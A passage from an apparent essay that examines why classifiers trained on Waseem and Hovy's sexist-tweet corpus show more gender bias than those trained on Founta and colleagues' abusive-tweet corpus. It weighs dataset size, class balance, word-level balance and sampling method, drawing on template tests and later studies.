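| CNN | random | 0.926 | 0.893 | 0.013 | 0.045 |
| CNN | FastText | 0.955 | 0.995 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| CNN | word2vec | 0.956 | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.021 |
| GRU | random | 0.919 | 0.850 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| GRU | FastText | 0.951 | 0.997 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
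| GRU | word2vec | 0.952 | 0.997 | 0.017 | 0.037 |
| α-GRU | random | 0.927 | 0.914 | 0.008 | 0.039 |
| α-GRU | FastText | 0.956 | 0.998 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| α-GRU | word2vec | 0.955 | 0.999 | 0.012 | 0.026 |

The smallest FPED on the sexist tweets, 0.136, is three times the largest on the abusive tweets, 0.045. The average is 0.267 on the sexist tweets and 0.022 on the abusive tweets.

FPED is the gap between the two false positive rates, so it can be converted into a number of sentences. If half of the 576 template pairs are harmless, an FPED of 0.365 means that the classifier wrongly flagged about 105 more of the 288 harmless sentences about women than of the matching 288 about men. An FPED of 0.045 corresponds to about 13 sentences, and 0.001 to about three sentences in total over all ten runs.

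The bias was towards female words in every experiment, so the classifiers for sexist tweets raised many more false alarms about women than about men and missed many fewer insults to women. On the abusive tweets, some of the gaps are so small that their direction hardly matters.

### Word vectors and architectures

On the sexist tweets, both kinds of pretrained vectors widened the gap in all three networks. The GRU's FPED, for example, rose from 0.136 with random vectors to 0.284 with FastText. Park and colleagues take this to confirm that pretrained vectors carry gender stereotypes into the classifier.

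On the abusive tweets, however, pretrained vectors lowered the FPED of the CNN and the α-GRU and raised it only for the GRU. In every network, FastText gave a larger FPED than word2vec on the sexist tweets and a smaller one on the abusive tweets. The vectors contained the same stereotypes both times, so the stereotypes can't explain the results unless the corpus also played a part. More likely, they matter when attention to gender helps a network predict the training labels.

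The GRU with random vectors had the lowest FPED on the sexist tweets, but that doesn't make it fair. Its template AUC was 0.536, close to guessing, so its scores for the template sentences had little to do with whether they were abusive.

Newer ways of turning text into numbers also changed the measured gender bias. Nascimento, Cavalcanti and Da Costa-Abreu (2024), in *Gender bias detection on hate speech classification*, trained six types of classifier on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and tested them on 10,728 template sentences with 24 gender words. GloVe and FastText, which give a word the same vector wherever it appears, tended to produce the larger gaps in missed hate speech. BERT and RoBERTa, language models that adjust a word's vector to its sentence, produced smaller gaps in false alarms with most of the classifiers, so pretraining doesn't always increase gender bias.

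The architecture had a smaller effect. The plain GRU had the lowest FPED with each set of vectors on the sexist tweets, but this pattern did not appear on the abusive tweets. Park and colleagues suggest that max-pooling and self-attention let a network focus on single words such as "woman". This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With word2vec, the CNN's FPED was 0.263 and the GRU's was 0.254, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs. The α-GRU also differs from the GRU in reading the tweet in both directions, so attention may not explain the difference in their scores.

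### The explanation, premise by premise

Park and colleagues conclude that the abusive-tweet corpus is less biased, "presumably due to its larger size, balance in classes, and systematic collection method". They ran no experiment to check this. Later, when they introduce a method for reducing bias, they drop the "presumably" and call it a fact that bias arises mainly from "the imbalance of labels and the limited size of data samples". Park's 2018 master's thesis, *Finding Good Representations of Emotions for Text Classification*, repeats the comparison and the original sentence unchanged.

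The explanation holds only if the abusive-tweet corpus is larger, better balanced and more systematically collected, and if these differences caused the smaller bias.

The abusive-tweet corpus is indeed more than three times as large, with 60,000 tweets against 18,000, and there is a reason to expect size to help. Dixon and colleagues argue that a network can learn to take context into account, but that with too little data, no training errors correct the cruder rule that a word like "gay" indicates abuse. Size alone isn't enough, though, because they found this bias in classifiers trained on 127,820 Wikipedia comments, about twice as many texts as in the abusive-tweet corpus.

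The premise about balance is false if "balance" is used in its usual sense of roughly equal classes. The sexist-tweet corpus is more balanced, with 33% of its tweets positive compared with 18.5% in the abusive-tweet corpus. It is still more balanced when its racist tweets are excluded.

Park and colleagues may instead have used "balance" to mean the number of harmless tweets, which is about 49,000 in the abusive-tweet corpus and 12,000 in the sexist-tweet corpus. More harmless tweets give a classifier more examples of "woman" in ordinary use. But this is an advantage of size, and counting it again under "balance" adds no new cause. The 49,000 also include about 13,500 spam tweets, and a classifier may learn little from these about how people talk about women.

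Balance could also be measured for each word. Dixon and colleagues aimed for this when they added harmless texts to their corpus until comments with each chosen identity term were no more often toxic than comments in general. Park and colleagues come close to the same idea when they blame the bias on frequent female words in sexist tweets and a "lack of negative samples". On this reading the premise may well be true. Word-level balance would also explain the bias better than class balance, because a classifier learns about "woman" from the tweets that contain it. But Park and colleagues wrote "balance in classes", and they don't report how often gender words occur in either class of either corpus.

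"Systematic collection" is harder to judge, because Park and colleagues use "systematic" to describe both Founta and colleagues' boosted random sampling and the trial rounds that settled their list of labels. Sampling determines which tweets containing "woman" enter a corpus, and the list of labels determines which of those tweets can count as abusive. Either could affect gender bias, though to different degrees.

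Waseem and Hovy were also systematic in the everyday sense, since they used fixed search terms and eleven written tests. Their corpus differs in that several of the terms were about women and feminism, so the search itself tied the topic of gender to hostility. If sampling matters, this link is probably the reason, and a researcher could create the same link through a very orderly procedure.

### Why two corpora cannot separate the causes

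Even if all three descriptions were right, the causal premise would still need support, because Park and colleagues compared only two corpora. Three possible causes, each present or absent, give eight possible kinds of corpus. If the effects of the causes simply add up, estimating them separately still takes at least four corpora, such as a baseline and three others that each change one thing.

The two corpora also differ in many ways that the explanation leaves out:

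| | Sexist-tweet corpus | Abusive-tweet corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | search for 17 terms | random tweets, plus negative ones with offensive words |
| Topics | feminism, a cooking show, religion, race | whatever people were posting |
| Authors | two accounts wrote most of the sexist tweets | anyone in the public stream |
| Posting dates | April 2013 to January 2016 | ten days in spring 2017 |
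| Labellers | two researchers, later also activists | crowd workers |
| Positive label | sexist | abusive or hateful |
| Spam | no separate label | 22.5%, which counts as harmless |
| Average length | 15.6 words | 17.9 words |

Some of these differences could easily produce a gender gap on their own. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, note that most of Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets are about the Australian cooking show. If people repeatedly attack its female contestants, a classifier may learn to associate women with abuse from this one topic. The dates, reported in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023), matter because topics and slang change, and nearly three years of arguments about feminism differ in language from ten days of general conversation.

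The label is perhaps the most important item in the table. Sexism is by definition about gender, so tweets labelled "sexist" will tend to contain gender words however carefully researchers collect them, whereas abusive tweets can be about anything.

The choice of corpora also favours the abusive tweets. Park describes noticing the bias while working on an earlier classifier for the sexist and racist tweets. The sexist-tweet corpus was therefore in the study because it was visibly biased, and almost any other corpus would probably have looked better beside it.

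Racial bias provides a partial check on whether size and systematic collection make classifiers fairer in general. If they do, Founta and colleagues' abusive-tweet corpus should do well on race too. Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter corpora and ran it on tweets by users whose language resembled that of either Black or white Americans. The classifier trained on a 91,951-tweet version of Founta and colleagues' corpus labelled 17.8% of tweets in the Black group and 8.0% in the white group as abusive, a ratio of 2.2. The one trained on Waseem and Hovy's corpus labelled 8.3% and 4.8% as sexist, a ratio of 1.7.

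These tweets were unlabeled, so some of the differences may reflect how the groups tweet, such as how often each swears, rather than the classifiers' errors. Still, the larger corpus shows no sign of an advantage here, and whatever reduced its gender bias does not seem to have reduced bias in general.

### Sexism labels and abuse templates

Another problem is that the template test suits one corpus much better than the other. The test counts insults to men as abusive, but a classifier trained to find sexism cannot be expected to flag them.

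A hypothetical sexism classifier with no false associations shows how much this mismatch could matter. It gives high scores to the 288 insults to women and low scores to the other 864 sentences. With a threshold between the two groups, it raises no false alarms about either gender, so its FPED is 0. It catches every insult to a woman but misses every insult to a man, so its FNED is 1, the worst possible value. Its template AUC is 0.75 because its scores don't separate insults to men from harmless sentences.

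Suppose Park and colleagues set the equal-error-rate threshold on the template sentences. The imagined classifier misses half of the abusive sentences and flags no harmless ones, so the threshold has to drop until the two error rates match. It ends up among the low scores, where tiny differences in score determine what the classifier flags.

| Order of the low-scoring sentences | FPED | FNED | Template AUC |
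|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| harmless ones about women just above all those about men | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |

In the random case, the classifier flags a third of the low-scoring sentences of every kind. In the other case, the error rates are not equal until the threshold is below the scores of all 288 harmless sentences about women. Scoring sentences about women as little as 0.001 higher can therefore produce the largest possible FPED.

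The mismatch could therefore explain a good part of the results on the sexist tweets, including much of the low template AUC and some of the FNED. Gender bias alone could not explain an AUC this low. Even if every sentence about women outscored every sentence about men, a classifier that ranked the sentences perfectly within each gender would have an AUC of 0.75. None of the nine exceeded 0.661, so they must also have failed to recognise many insults, or have given quite different scores to different words for the same gender or to different sentence patterns.

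The mismatch in definitions cannot by itself produce a positive FPED, because the harmless sentences are harmless under either definition. On the sexist tweets, FPED and FNED never differ by more than 0.05 within a row, whereas the unbiased classifier above would have an FPED of 0 and an FNED of 0.67. So the lean towards female words was real, but the mismatch may have exaggerated its size.

On the abusive tweets, the opposite may have happened. When a classifier separates abusive and harmless sentences almost perfectly, even a substantial lean may not push any sentence across the threshold. The limit can be worked out. At the equal-error-rate threshold, let *e* be the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flags, which is also the share of abusive ones that it misses. Each flagged harmless sentence outscores each missed abusive one, so at least *e*² of all abusive–harmless pairs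 are in the wrong order:

$$1-\mathrm{AUC}\ \ge\ e^2$$

With an AUC of 0.999, *e* can be at most 0.032. The overall error rate is the midpoint of the two genders' rates, so the gap between them can't exceed 2*e*, or about 0.06. If the threshold is chosen using the template sentences, the near-perfect template AUCs therefore guarantee a low FPED and FNED, even if the word "woman" still raises the score.

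The best evidence that training on the abusive tweets actually produced less gender bias comes from the weakest classifier trained on them, the GRU with random vectors. Its template AUC was only 0.850. A flagged abusive sentence always scores higher than an unflagged harmless one, so the AUC is at least (1 − *e*)², and the error rate *e* must have been at least 0.078. An error rate that high allows a gap of 0.16 or more between the genders, but the measured FPED was 0.010 and the FNED 0.036. The classifier made many mistakes, about equally often for both genders. This too assumes that the threshold was set on the template sentences. If it was set on real tweets, nearly all the template sentences could have fallen on the same side of it, which would also give small gaps.

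The vocabulary of the templates also helped the abusive-tweet corpus. Park's thesis lists more of the offensive words than the paper does, including "stupid", "pathetic", "kill" and several common swear words. The boosted tweets in Founta and colleagues' corpus gave classifiers many examples of this kind of abuse. Much of the sexism that Waseem and Hovy labelled consists of stereotypes and hostile arguments, which no template sentence resembles.

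A partial rerun suggests that the exact set-up affects the size of the bias on the sexist tweets but not whether it appears. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* used 12,097 of the tweets, a different recurrent network and 76,497 template sentences, lengthened with neutral text to an average of 17.5 words. The FPED was 0.147 and the FNED 0.204, both lower than in any of Park and colleagues' networks with pretrained vectors. The neutral text may have diluted the effect of the gender word, which makes up a fifth of a sentence like "You are a nice woman". The FPED was still more than three times the highest value on the abusive tweets.

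A test on the corpora's own tweets gives a very different result. In *Adversarial Discriminator to Mitigate Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Park and Cho (2023; Jaeil Park, not the Ji Ho Park of the 2018 paper) used fBERT, a version of BERT further trained on offensive tweets. They took the tweets with gender words from each corpus and added a copy of each with the gender reversed. The test sentences were therefore real tweets, labelled by the same standard as the training data, with the same content for both genders.

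Before any correction for bias, the false positive rates for women and men differed by 0.39 percentage points on Waseem and Hovy's corpus and by 0.26 points on Founta and colleagues'. The false negative rates differed by 0.94 and 0.25 points. Founta and colleagues' corpus still has the smaller gaps, but all four gaps are below one percentage point, whereas the 2018 classifiers for sexist tweets had gaps of 13 to 37 points on templates.

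Part of this improvement may be due to fBERT, a much stronger model than the 2018 networks. Real tweets also contain many other words that indicate abuse, so a gender word has less influence on the score than it does in a short template sentence. Running fBERT on the templates would have shown how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the test, but Park and Cho did not do this.

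## What class balance and dataset size do to a gender word

Class balance is the share of all tweets in a corpus that are labeled abusive. A word's abusive share is the same figure for only the tweets that contain that word. A corpus can be one-third abusive even though nearly all its tweets with "woman" are abusive. Park and colleagues attributed the smaller bias they found with the abusive-tweet corpus to "balance in classes", but in a simple model of a classifier, each word's abusive share appears to matter far more.

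### How much evidence a word carries

The model is naive Bayes, a word-counting classifier to which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, still give a chapter. It ignores word order and assumes that, within each class, every word occurs independently of the others. For a tweet with the words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, Bayes' rule then gives the odds of abuse:

$$\frac{P(\text{abusive}\mid w_1,\dots,w_n)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid w_1,\dots,w_n)}=\frac{P(\text{abusive})}{P(\text{harmless})}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(w_i\mid\text{abusive})}{P(w_i\mid\text{harmless})}$$

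The first fraction on the right is the number of abusive tweets in the corpus divided by the number of harmless ones. Each word contributes the ratio of its frequency in abusive tweets to its frequency in harmless ones. A ratio above 1 is evidence of abuse, and a ratio of 1 makes no difference.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 abusive and 2,000 harmless tweets, and "woman" appears in 100 of the abusive ones (10%) and 40 of the harmless ones (2%). The ratio of these two rates is 5. If the other words in a tweet carry no evidence, the odds that it is abusive start at 1 to 2, and "woman" raises them to 5 to 2, a probability of 71%. This equals the share of tweets containing "woman" that are abusive (100 of 140).

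Gender bias also depends on the male word. If "man" appears in 5% of both classes, its ratio is 1, and replacing "man" with "woman" multiplies the odds of abuse by five. If "man" also had a ratio of 5, the classifier would raise many false alarms about both genders, but with no gap between them.

The two kinds of balance are related by a short formula. If *s* is the abusive share of a word and *b* is the class balance, the word's ratio is

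$$r=\frac{s/(1-s)}{b/(1-b)}$$

A word is therefore no evidence of whether a tweet is abusive when the share of abusive tweets among those containing it equals the share in the whole corpus. In the example, this would be true of "woman" if a third of the tweets containing it were abusive instead of half.

### Copying, doubling and adding tweets

The example makes it possible to compare several changes to the corpus:

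| Change | Abusive tweets (with "woman") | Harmless tweets (with "woman") | Class balance | Abusive share of "woman" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 (100) | 2,000 (40) | 33% | 71% | 5 |
| copy every abusive tweet once | 2,000 (200) | 2,000 (40) | 50% | 83% | 5 |
| double the corpus by the same search | 2,000 (200) | 4,000 (80) | 33% | 71% | 5 |
| add 160 random harmless tweets | 1,000 (100) | 2,160 (43) | 32% | 70% | 5 |
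| add 160 harmless tweets with "woman" | 1,000 (100) | 2,160 (200) | 32% | 33% | 1.1 |

Copying abusive tweets until the classes are equal leaves the ratio at 5, because "woman" still appears in 10% of the abusive tweets. But it increases the share of tweets containing "woman" that are abusive.

Class balance can still change the number of false alarms if the threshold stays fixed. Suppose "nice" has a ratio of 0.25. In the original corpus, "nice woman" has a 38% probability of being abusive and "nice man" 11%, so a classifier with a 50% threshold flags neither. After the copying, the probabilities are 56% and 20%, and the classifier flags only "nice woman". But copying doubles the odds for every tweet, so their order stays the same. If the developer resets the threshold to the equal-error-rate point, as Park and colleagues did, the new gap disappears.

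Experiments with real comments show this general shift. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020), adding harmless Wikipedia comments to the training data made classifiers miss more abuse but recognise more of the harmless tweets in Founta and colleagues' dataset. Tripling the data at a fixed class ratio left average accuracy unchanged. These tests measured accuracy and did not examine gender words.

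Doubling the corpus with the same search also leaves the ratio at 5, so it gives the classifier a more precise estimate of the skew without reducing it. With 3,000 tweets, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 3.5 to 7.2. With 6,000, it runs from about 3.9 to 6.4.

Only the last change in the table has much effect on the ratio for "woman", which falls to 1.08 even though the corpus grows by only about 5% and the class balance hardly changes. Adding 160 random harmless tweets has the same effect on size and class balance but leaves the ratio at 5, because only about three of them contain "woman".

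### Dixon and colleagues' experiment

Dixon and colleagues compared how often certain terms appeared in toxic comments and in all comments in the Wikipedia data used to train their classifier. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of the comments in their general test set were toxic. If the training data had the same class balance, nearly 60% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic, and the word was about 13 times as common in toxic comments as in non-toxic ones. "Queer" appeared in 0.30% of toxic comments and 0.06% of all comments, while "feminist" appeared in 0.05% of both. The published table covers 13 terms but not "woman", "man", "female" or "male".

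They trained three versions of the same convolutional network, ten times each:

- The baseline used the 127,820 labelled comments.
- The balanced version also used 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen because they contained the most skewed identity terms.
- The control used the original comments and 4,620 randomly chosen passages from Wikipedia articles.

For each skewed term, Dixon and colleagues added enough encyclopedia passages to bring its ratio down to about 1. They assumed these passages were harmless instead of labelling each one, then checked 1,000 and confirmed this for 99.5%.

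The published percentages imply that "gay" alone needed about 3,200 additions and all the listed terms together about 4,900. The total is close to the actual 4,620, though it does not account for comments that contain more than one of the terms.

| Measure | Baseline | Random additions | Balancing additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC, template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
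| FPED | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| FNED | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| Summed gaps in pinned AUC | 6.37 | 6.84 | 4.07 |

The last row adds up how far each term's pinned AUC is from the AUC on all template sentences. The FPED and FNED values are probably totals over the ten runs, because with roughly fifty terms, neither value can exceed about 25 in a single run. If so, the average FPED per run is 7.4 for the baseline, 7.8 for the control and 5.3 for the balanced version.

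The balancing additions reduced FPED by 29%, while the random additions raised it by 5%. Both sets contained the same number of harmless passages from the same source, so corpus size and class balance cannot explain the different results. The main remaining difference is that the balancing set supplied harmless uses of the skewed terms.

The experiment is a weak test of size, however, because it enlarged the corpus by only 3.6%. Several times as much data might still have reduced the bias. Balancing also left more than two-thirds of the FPED in place. One possible reason is that article prose differs from conversation, so the network may have learned that "gay" is harmless in an encyclopedia without learning the same for comments.

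Dixon and colleagues balanced the terms separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be shorter and the network was sensitive to length. In the tweet example, suppose that 90 of the 100 abusive tweets with "woman" are short, but only 10 of the 40 harmless ones are. Adding 160 long harmless tweets would bring the overall ratio close to 1, yet 90% of the short tweets with "woman" would still be abusive. A network could then treat the word as a sign of abuse only in short texts, which include template sentences.

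Dixon and colleagues do not report matching the lengths of the random and balancing passages, so any difference in length could account for some of the improvement.

### Larger tests on pretrained models

Later experiments changed the balance of identity mentions far more. Most used the Civil Comments corpus of online news comments and BERT, a model already trained on large amounts of other text. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group when test comments are grouped by label and by whether they mention an identity.

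Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested equalising the sizes of the two classes and equalising all four combinations of label and identity mention. In their training data, 16.4% of the comments that mentioned an identity were toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. They tried each kind of balancing in two ways, either deleting comments from the larger groups or drawing comments from the smaller groups more often. The comment counts below are calculated from the group sizes they report.

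| Training data | Different comments | Classes equal | Identity mentions balanced | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 269,000 | no | no | 61.3% |
| classes equalised by redrawing | 269,000 | yes | no | 67.5% |
| classes equalised by deletion | 61,000 | yes | no | 51.2% |
| combinations equalised by redrawing | 269,000 | yes | yes | 72.0% |
| combinations equalised by deletion | 51,000 | yes | yes | 71.8% |

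The two rows with deletion come close to a controlled experiment. Both have equal classes and similar numbers of comments, but accuracy is 20 points higher when identity mentions are balanced too. Accuracy is also more than 10 points higher with the smallest corpus than with the full one, which has more than five times as many comments. Equalising the classes alone helped with one method and hurt with the other. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that researchers should question the advice to "just collect more data".

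Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, kept the total amount of data constant and the classes equal while varying the size of the smaller group within each class from 5% to 100% of the larger. They did this for ordinary training and for a second stage that retrains only the network's last layer on fresh data. On Civil Comments, worst-group accuracy depended closely on the group ratio, and the second stage brought significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the first stage's. This is good evidence that the balance of identity mentions matters when size and class balance are fixed, but Hill and colleagues combined women, men, religions and other groups into a single "identity" category.

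Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, reports results for women and men separately. He trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset. In one version, he gave more weight to comments with rare combinations of identity and label, which changes the effective balance without adding text.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
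|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC (low means false alarms) | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.865 | 0.925 |
| BNSP AUC (low means missed abuse) | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.964 | 0.857 |
| Extra errors compared with other comments, threshold 0.5 | 3.6 points | 4.1 points | 5.1 points | 5.9 points |

The first two rows change as the word-count model predicts. When a gender word stops counting as evidence of abuse, harmless comments with that word score lower relative to abusive comments without it. The scores of abusive comments with the word drop by the same amount, so these comments are harder to separate from harmless comments without it.

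The third row did not improve because the reweighting made the scores less reliable as probabilities and gave a small share of harmless comments very high scores. The ranking improved, but the extra errors at a fixed threshold did not fall.

Surana's results also show that balancing identity mentions can leave gender bias unchanged. BPSN AUC rose by 0.060 for both genders, so the score for men remained 0.015 lower than the score for women. Balancing made the classifier less likely to treat a mention of either gender as a sign of abuse, but the gap between women and men was already small.

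Some studies changed both kinds of balance at once, so their effects cannot be separated. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2020) used templates and a paraphrasing program to write extra comments, then sampled 50,000 from each combination of toxicity and identity mention. This raised the toxic share of the training data from about 8% to 50%. The false positive rate of the paper's logistic regression rose from 3% to 10% on comments that mentioned an identity and from 1% to 6% on the others. The ratio between the two rates fell from 3 to 1.7, but the gap grew from 2 to 4 percentage points. Much of the rise in false positives probably came from the new class balance, which makes a classifier more likely to flag any comment.

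### Where neural networks depart from the word-count model

Naive Bayes is useful for explaining how a corpus affects what a classifier learns about a word, but it is poor at classifying abuse. When Reichert and colleagues used it as a baseline, it detected only about 5% of toxic comments. Neural networks differ from it in ways that affect how they handle gender words.

A network can give a word little weight even if its ratio is high. Naive Bayes adds the evidence of "woman" to that of "filthy" as though the two were independent. A network adjusts all its weights together to reduce its errors, so it gains little from "woman" if insults already identify most abusive tweets. The gender word is more useful when the abuse contains no telltale words, as in many of the stereotypes that Waseem and Hovy labelled sexist.

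Networks can also use context. In naive Bayes, "woman" contributes the same factor to "you are a good woman" as to an insult, but a network can learn that a combination of words is harmless if its training data has enough examples.

Bias can also spread between words. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021), classifiers were biased against certain words even when none of their training texts contained them. Naive Bayes can't link an unseen word to abuse because it has no counts for it, but a neural network can learn the link from words with similar vectors or from its earlier training. Correcting the counts for "woman" might therefore not be enough if the counts for "girl" and "wife" remain skewed.

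Copying the examples of a class would leave every word's ratio unchanged under naive Bayes, but it can help or harm a neural network. In *A little goes a long way* (2020), copying examples of the rare class helped BERT detect comments that attack people for their identity, but did not help a word-based logistic regression or a word-based convolutional network. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), LaBonte, Hill and colleagues equalised the classes in Civil Comments by showing BERT toxic comments more often or giving them more weight. Worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training, probably because the network overfitted to a small group of repeated comments. Stopping early seemed to prevent this.

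*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) presents the most serious challenge to the word-count model. The study trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the same Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues used. Some of its results nevertheless support the model. A 10% increase in the share of an identity term's mentions that were toxic was associated with a 6.3% increase in the term's false positive rate. A large increase in the negative associations that RoBERTa already had with the term accompanied an increase of only 3.7%.

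But changing the counts had little effect on the pretrained network's bias. On a second task, predicting people's occupations from their biographies, Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns within each occupation by deleting biographies, and the bias barely changed. On the Wikipedia comments, they deleted mentions of identity terms, either everywhere or only in toxic comments. Such changes reduced bias only in networks without pretraining. Steed and colleagues suggest that a word's counts are only a proxy for richer information about its context, since resampling doesn't change the sentences around the word.

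This result does not necessarily contradict Dixon and colleagues, who added harmless sentences instead of deleting toxic ones, and so supplied new contexts as well as changing the counts. It is harder to reconcile with Idrissi and colleagues, who improved a pretrained network by deletion alone. Some of the disagreement may be because the two teams used different corpora and measures, and because Idrissi and colleagues chose their settings for good worst-group accuracy. Word-level balance matters, but for pretrained networks a word's ratio does not reliably predict how much a correction will help.

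### What more data can do

The strongest argument for size is Dixon and colleagues' point that a network needs enough harmless uses of a word to learn its context. Rare words are the most likely to have too few. "Heterosexual" appears in 0.03% of the comments in their dataset, or about 38 of 127,820. At the same rate, a corpus of 18,000 tweets would contain about five examples, and chance could easily make most of them abusive. "Woman" is much more common, so chance alone is less likely to skew its examples in a small corpus.

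In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of dataset size by training language models on growing portions of two corpora. Each larger portion contained the smaller ones, and the test set stayed fixed. They averaged up to eleven runs for each size. Their measure, equalised odds, is the larger of the gaps in false positive rate and true positive rate between texts that mention a topic and texts that do not.

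On a corpus with 1.4 million training comments from news sites, the gap for mentions of religion generally kept shrinking after accuracy had levelled off. Random portions of a corpus should have roughly the same word ratios, so naive Bayes gives no reason to expect a steady improvement. The networks probably used the extra examples to learn more about context. More training data can therefore reduce bias, at least for religion and on a very large corpus.

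The second corpus, HateXplain, has 15,383 training posts from Twitter and the similar site Gab. The gap rose and fell as the data grew. Random starting conditions also had a large effect. DeBERTa-large's gap for religion varied between 0.11 and 0.30 across runs on the same data, while accuracy barely changed. HateXplain is nearly as small as the sexist-tweet corpus, so a single run on a corpus of that size could be quite misleading. Park and colleagues' averages over ten runs are more trustworthy, although they used different networks.

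Baldini and colleagues plot the effect of size only for religion, but they report gender results for BERT trained on the full set of news comments. The gap was 0.12 for comments mentioning women and 0.13 for those mentioning men. As in Surana's experiment, the classifier had nearly equal trouble with mentions of either gender.

No published experiment appears to vary the size or class balance of a tweet corpus and then measure the gap between women and men. The closest studies use news or Wikipedia comments, combine many identities, or measure accuracy alone. Researchers could test this directly with little effort by drawing 18,000 tweets from the abusive-tweet corpus, a third of them abusive, without selecting for gender words, and repeating the template test. If FPED stayed near 0.02, neither size nor class balance could explain why the sexist-tweet corpus produced an average of 0.267.

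## Keyword search against boosted random sampling

Park and colleagues end their explanation with "systematic collection", contrasting Founta and colleagues' boosted random sampling with Waseem and Hovy's keyword search. Either method can make a word more closely associated with abuse in the dataset than it is in ordinary conversation, but the two methods affect different words.

### Why nobody samples purely at random

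A purely random sample would avoid these artificial links, but it would contain very little abuse, which Founta and colleagues estimated at 0.1% to 3% of tweets. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers label random tweets from one day in September 2022. Of 30,000 English tweets, 58 (0.19%) were hateful. The average across eight languages was 0.29%.

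At the English rate, a random corpus of 18,000 tweets would contain about 35 hateful ones, and a researcher who wanted 3,000 would have to label more than 1.5 million tweets. Tonneau and colleagues counted only attacks on protected groups as hateful, so abuse in the wider sense is more common. But even if 3% of tweets were abusive, labellers would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones.

### How each method links words to labels

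A keyword search can link a word to abuse even if the word itself makes no difference. Suppose a researcher combines the results of two searches, one on a hostile topic that often involves women and one on a calmer topic that rarely does:

| | Search A | Search B | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| of these, abusive | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Tweets with "woman" | 400 | 40 | 440 |
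| of these, abusive | 240 | 4 | 244 |

In search A, 60% of the tweets are abusive whether or not they contain "woman". In search B, the figure is 10% either way. But in the whole corpus, 55% of the tweets with "woman" are abusive, compared with 27% of all tweets, and the word is 3.4 times as frequent in abusive tweets as in harmless ones. A classifier would learn to treat the word as a sign of abuse because most tweets containing it come from search A, where abuse is more common.

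Boosted random sampling mainly affects offensive words. The tweets that Founta and colleagues added all contained an offensive word, and most were abusive, so these words became strong evidence of abuse. The boosting affects "woman" only if the word is more common in the added tweets than in the random ones.

### "Football" as a sign of abuse

Wiegand and colleagues looked for such links by ranking the words in each corpus by pointwise mutual information (PMI). This measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance:

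$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,\text{abusive})=\log_2\frac{P(w,\text{abusive})}{P(w)\,P(\text{abusive})}=\log_2\frac{s}{b}$$

As before, *s* is the share of tweets containing the word that are abusive, and *b* is the class balance, here the share of all tweets in the corpus that are abusive. PMI is zero if the word is no evidence of whether a tweet is abusive. If 71% of the tweets with "woman" are abusive in a corpus that is 33% abusive, the PMI is about 1.1, so the word and the abusive label occur together a little more than twice as often as they would by chance.

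The highest possible PMI depends on the class balance. It is 1.5 for Wiegand and colleagues' copy of Waseem and Hovy's corpus and 2.8 for their copy of Founta and colleagues', so only the rankings can be compared between the two. PMI also favours rare words, since a word that appears in only three tweets gets the maximum if all three are abusive.

The ten highest-ranked words in Founta and colleagues' corpus are all swear words, insults or forms of the N-word, including "bitch" (ranked first), "idiot" and "asshole". In Waseem and Hovy's corpus, the top ten are "commentator", "comedian", "football", "announcer", "pedophile", "mankind", "sexist", "sport", "outlaw" and "driver". Most of these are ordinary words, and several come from tweets about whether women should commentate on football.

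To test how such words affect a classifier, Wiegand and colleagues trained one on Waseem and Hovy's corpus and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% were, so it wrongly flagged at least two-thirds of the harmless tweets.

They also used F1 to measure how much the classifier depended on such words within the corpus. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are abusive) and recall (the share of abusive texts that the classifier flags). They averaged it over the abusive and the harmless class.

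| Words available to the classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| all words | 80.5 |
| all except the 17 search terms | 76.3 |
| all except 25 topic words such as "football" | 74.7 |

The 25 topic words were among the 100 words most strongly correlated with abuse, but Wiegand and colleagues judged that they had no real connection with it. The search terms were also skewed, with "WomenAgainstFeminism" associated with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones.

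The word-removal test is weaker evidence than the 500 tweets. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* objects that the training and test tweets came from the same topics, which may have raised the scores. The test also lacks a control that removes 25 other strongly correlated words. Removing any 25 useful words would probably lower F1 somewhat, so part of the drop may be unrelated to topic.

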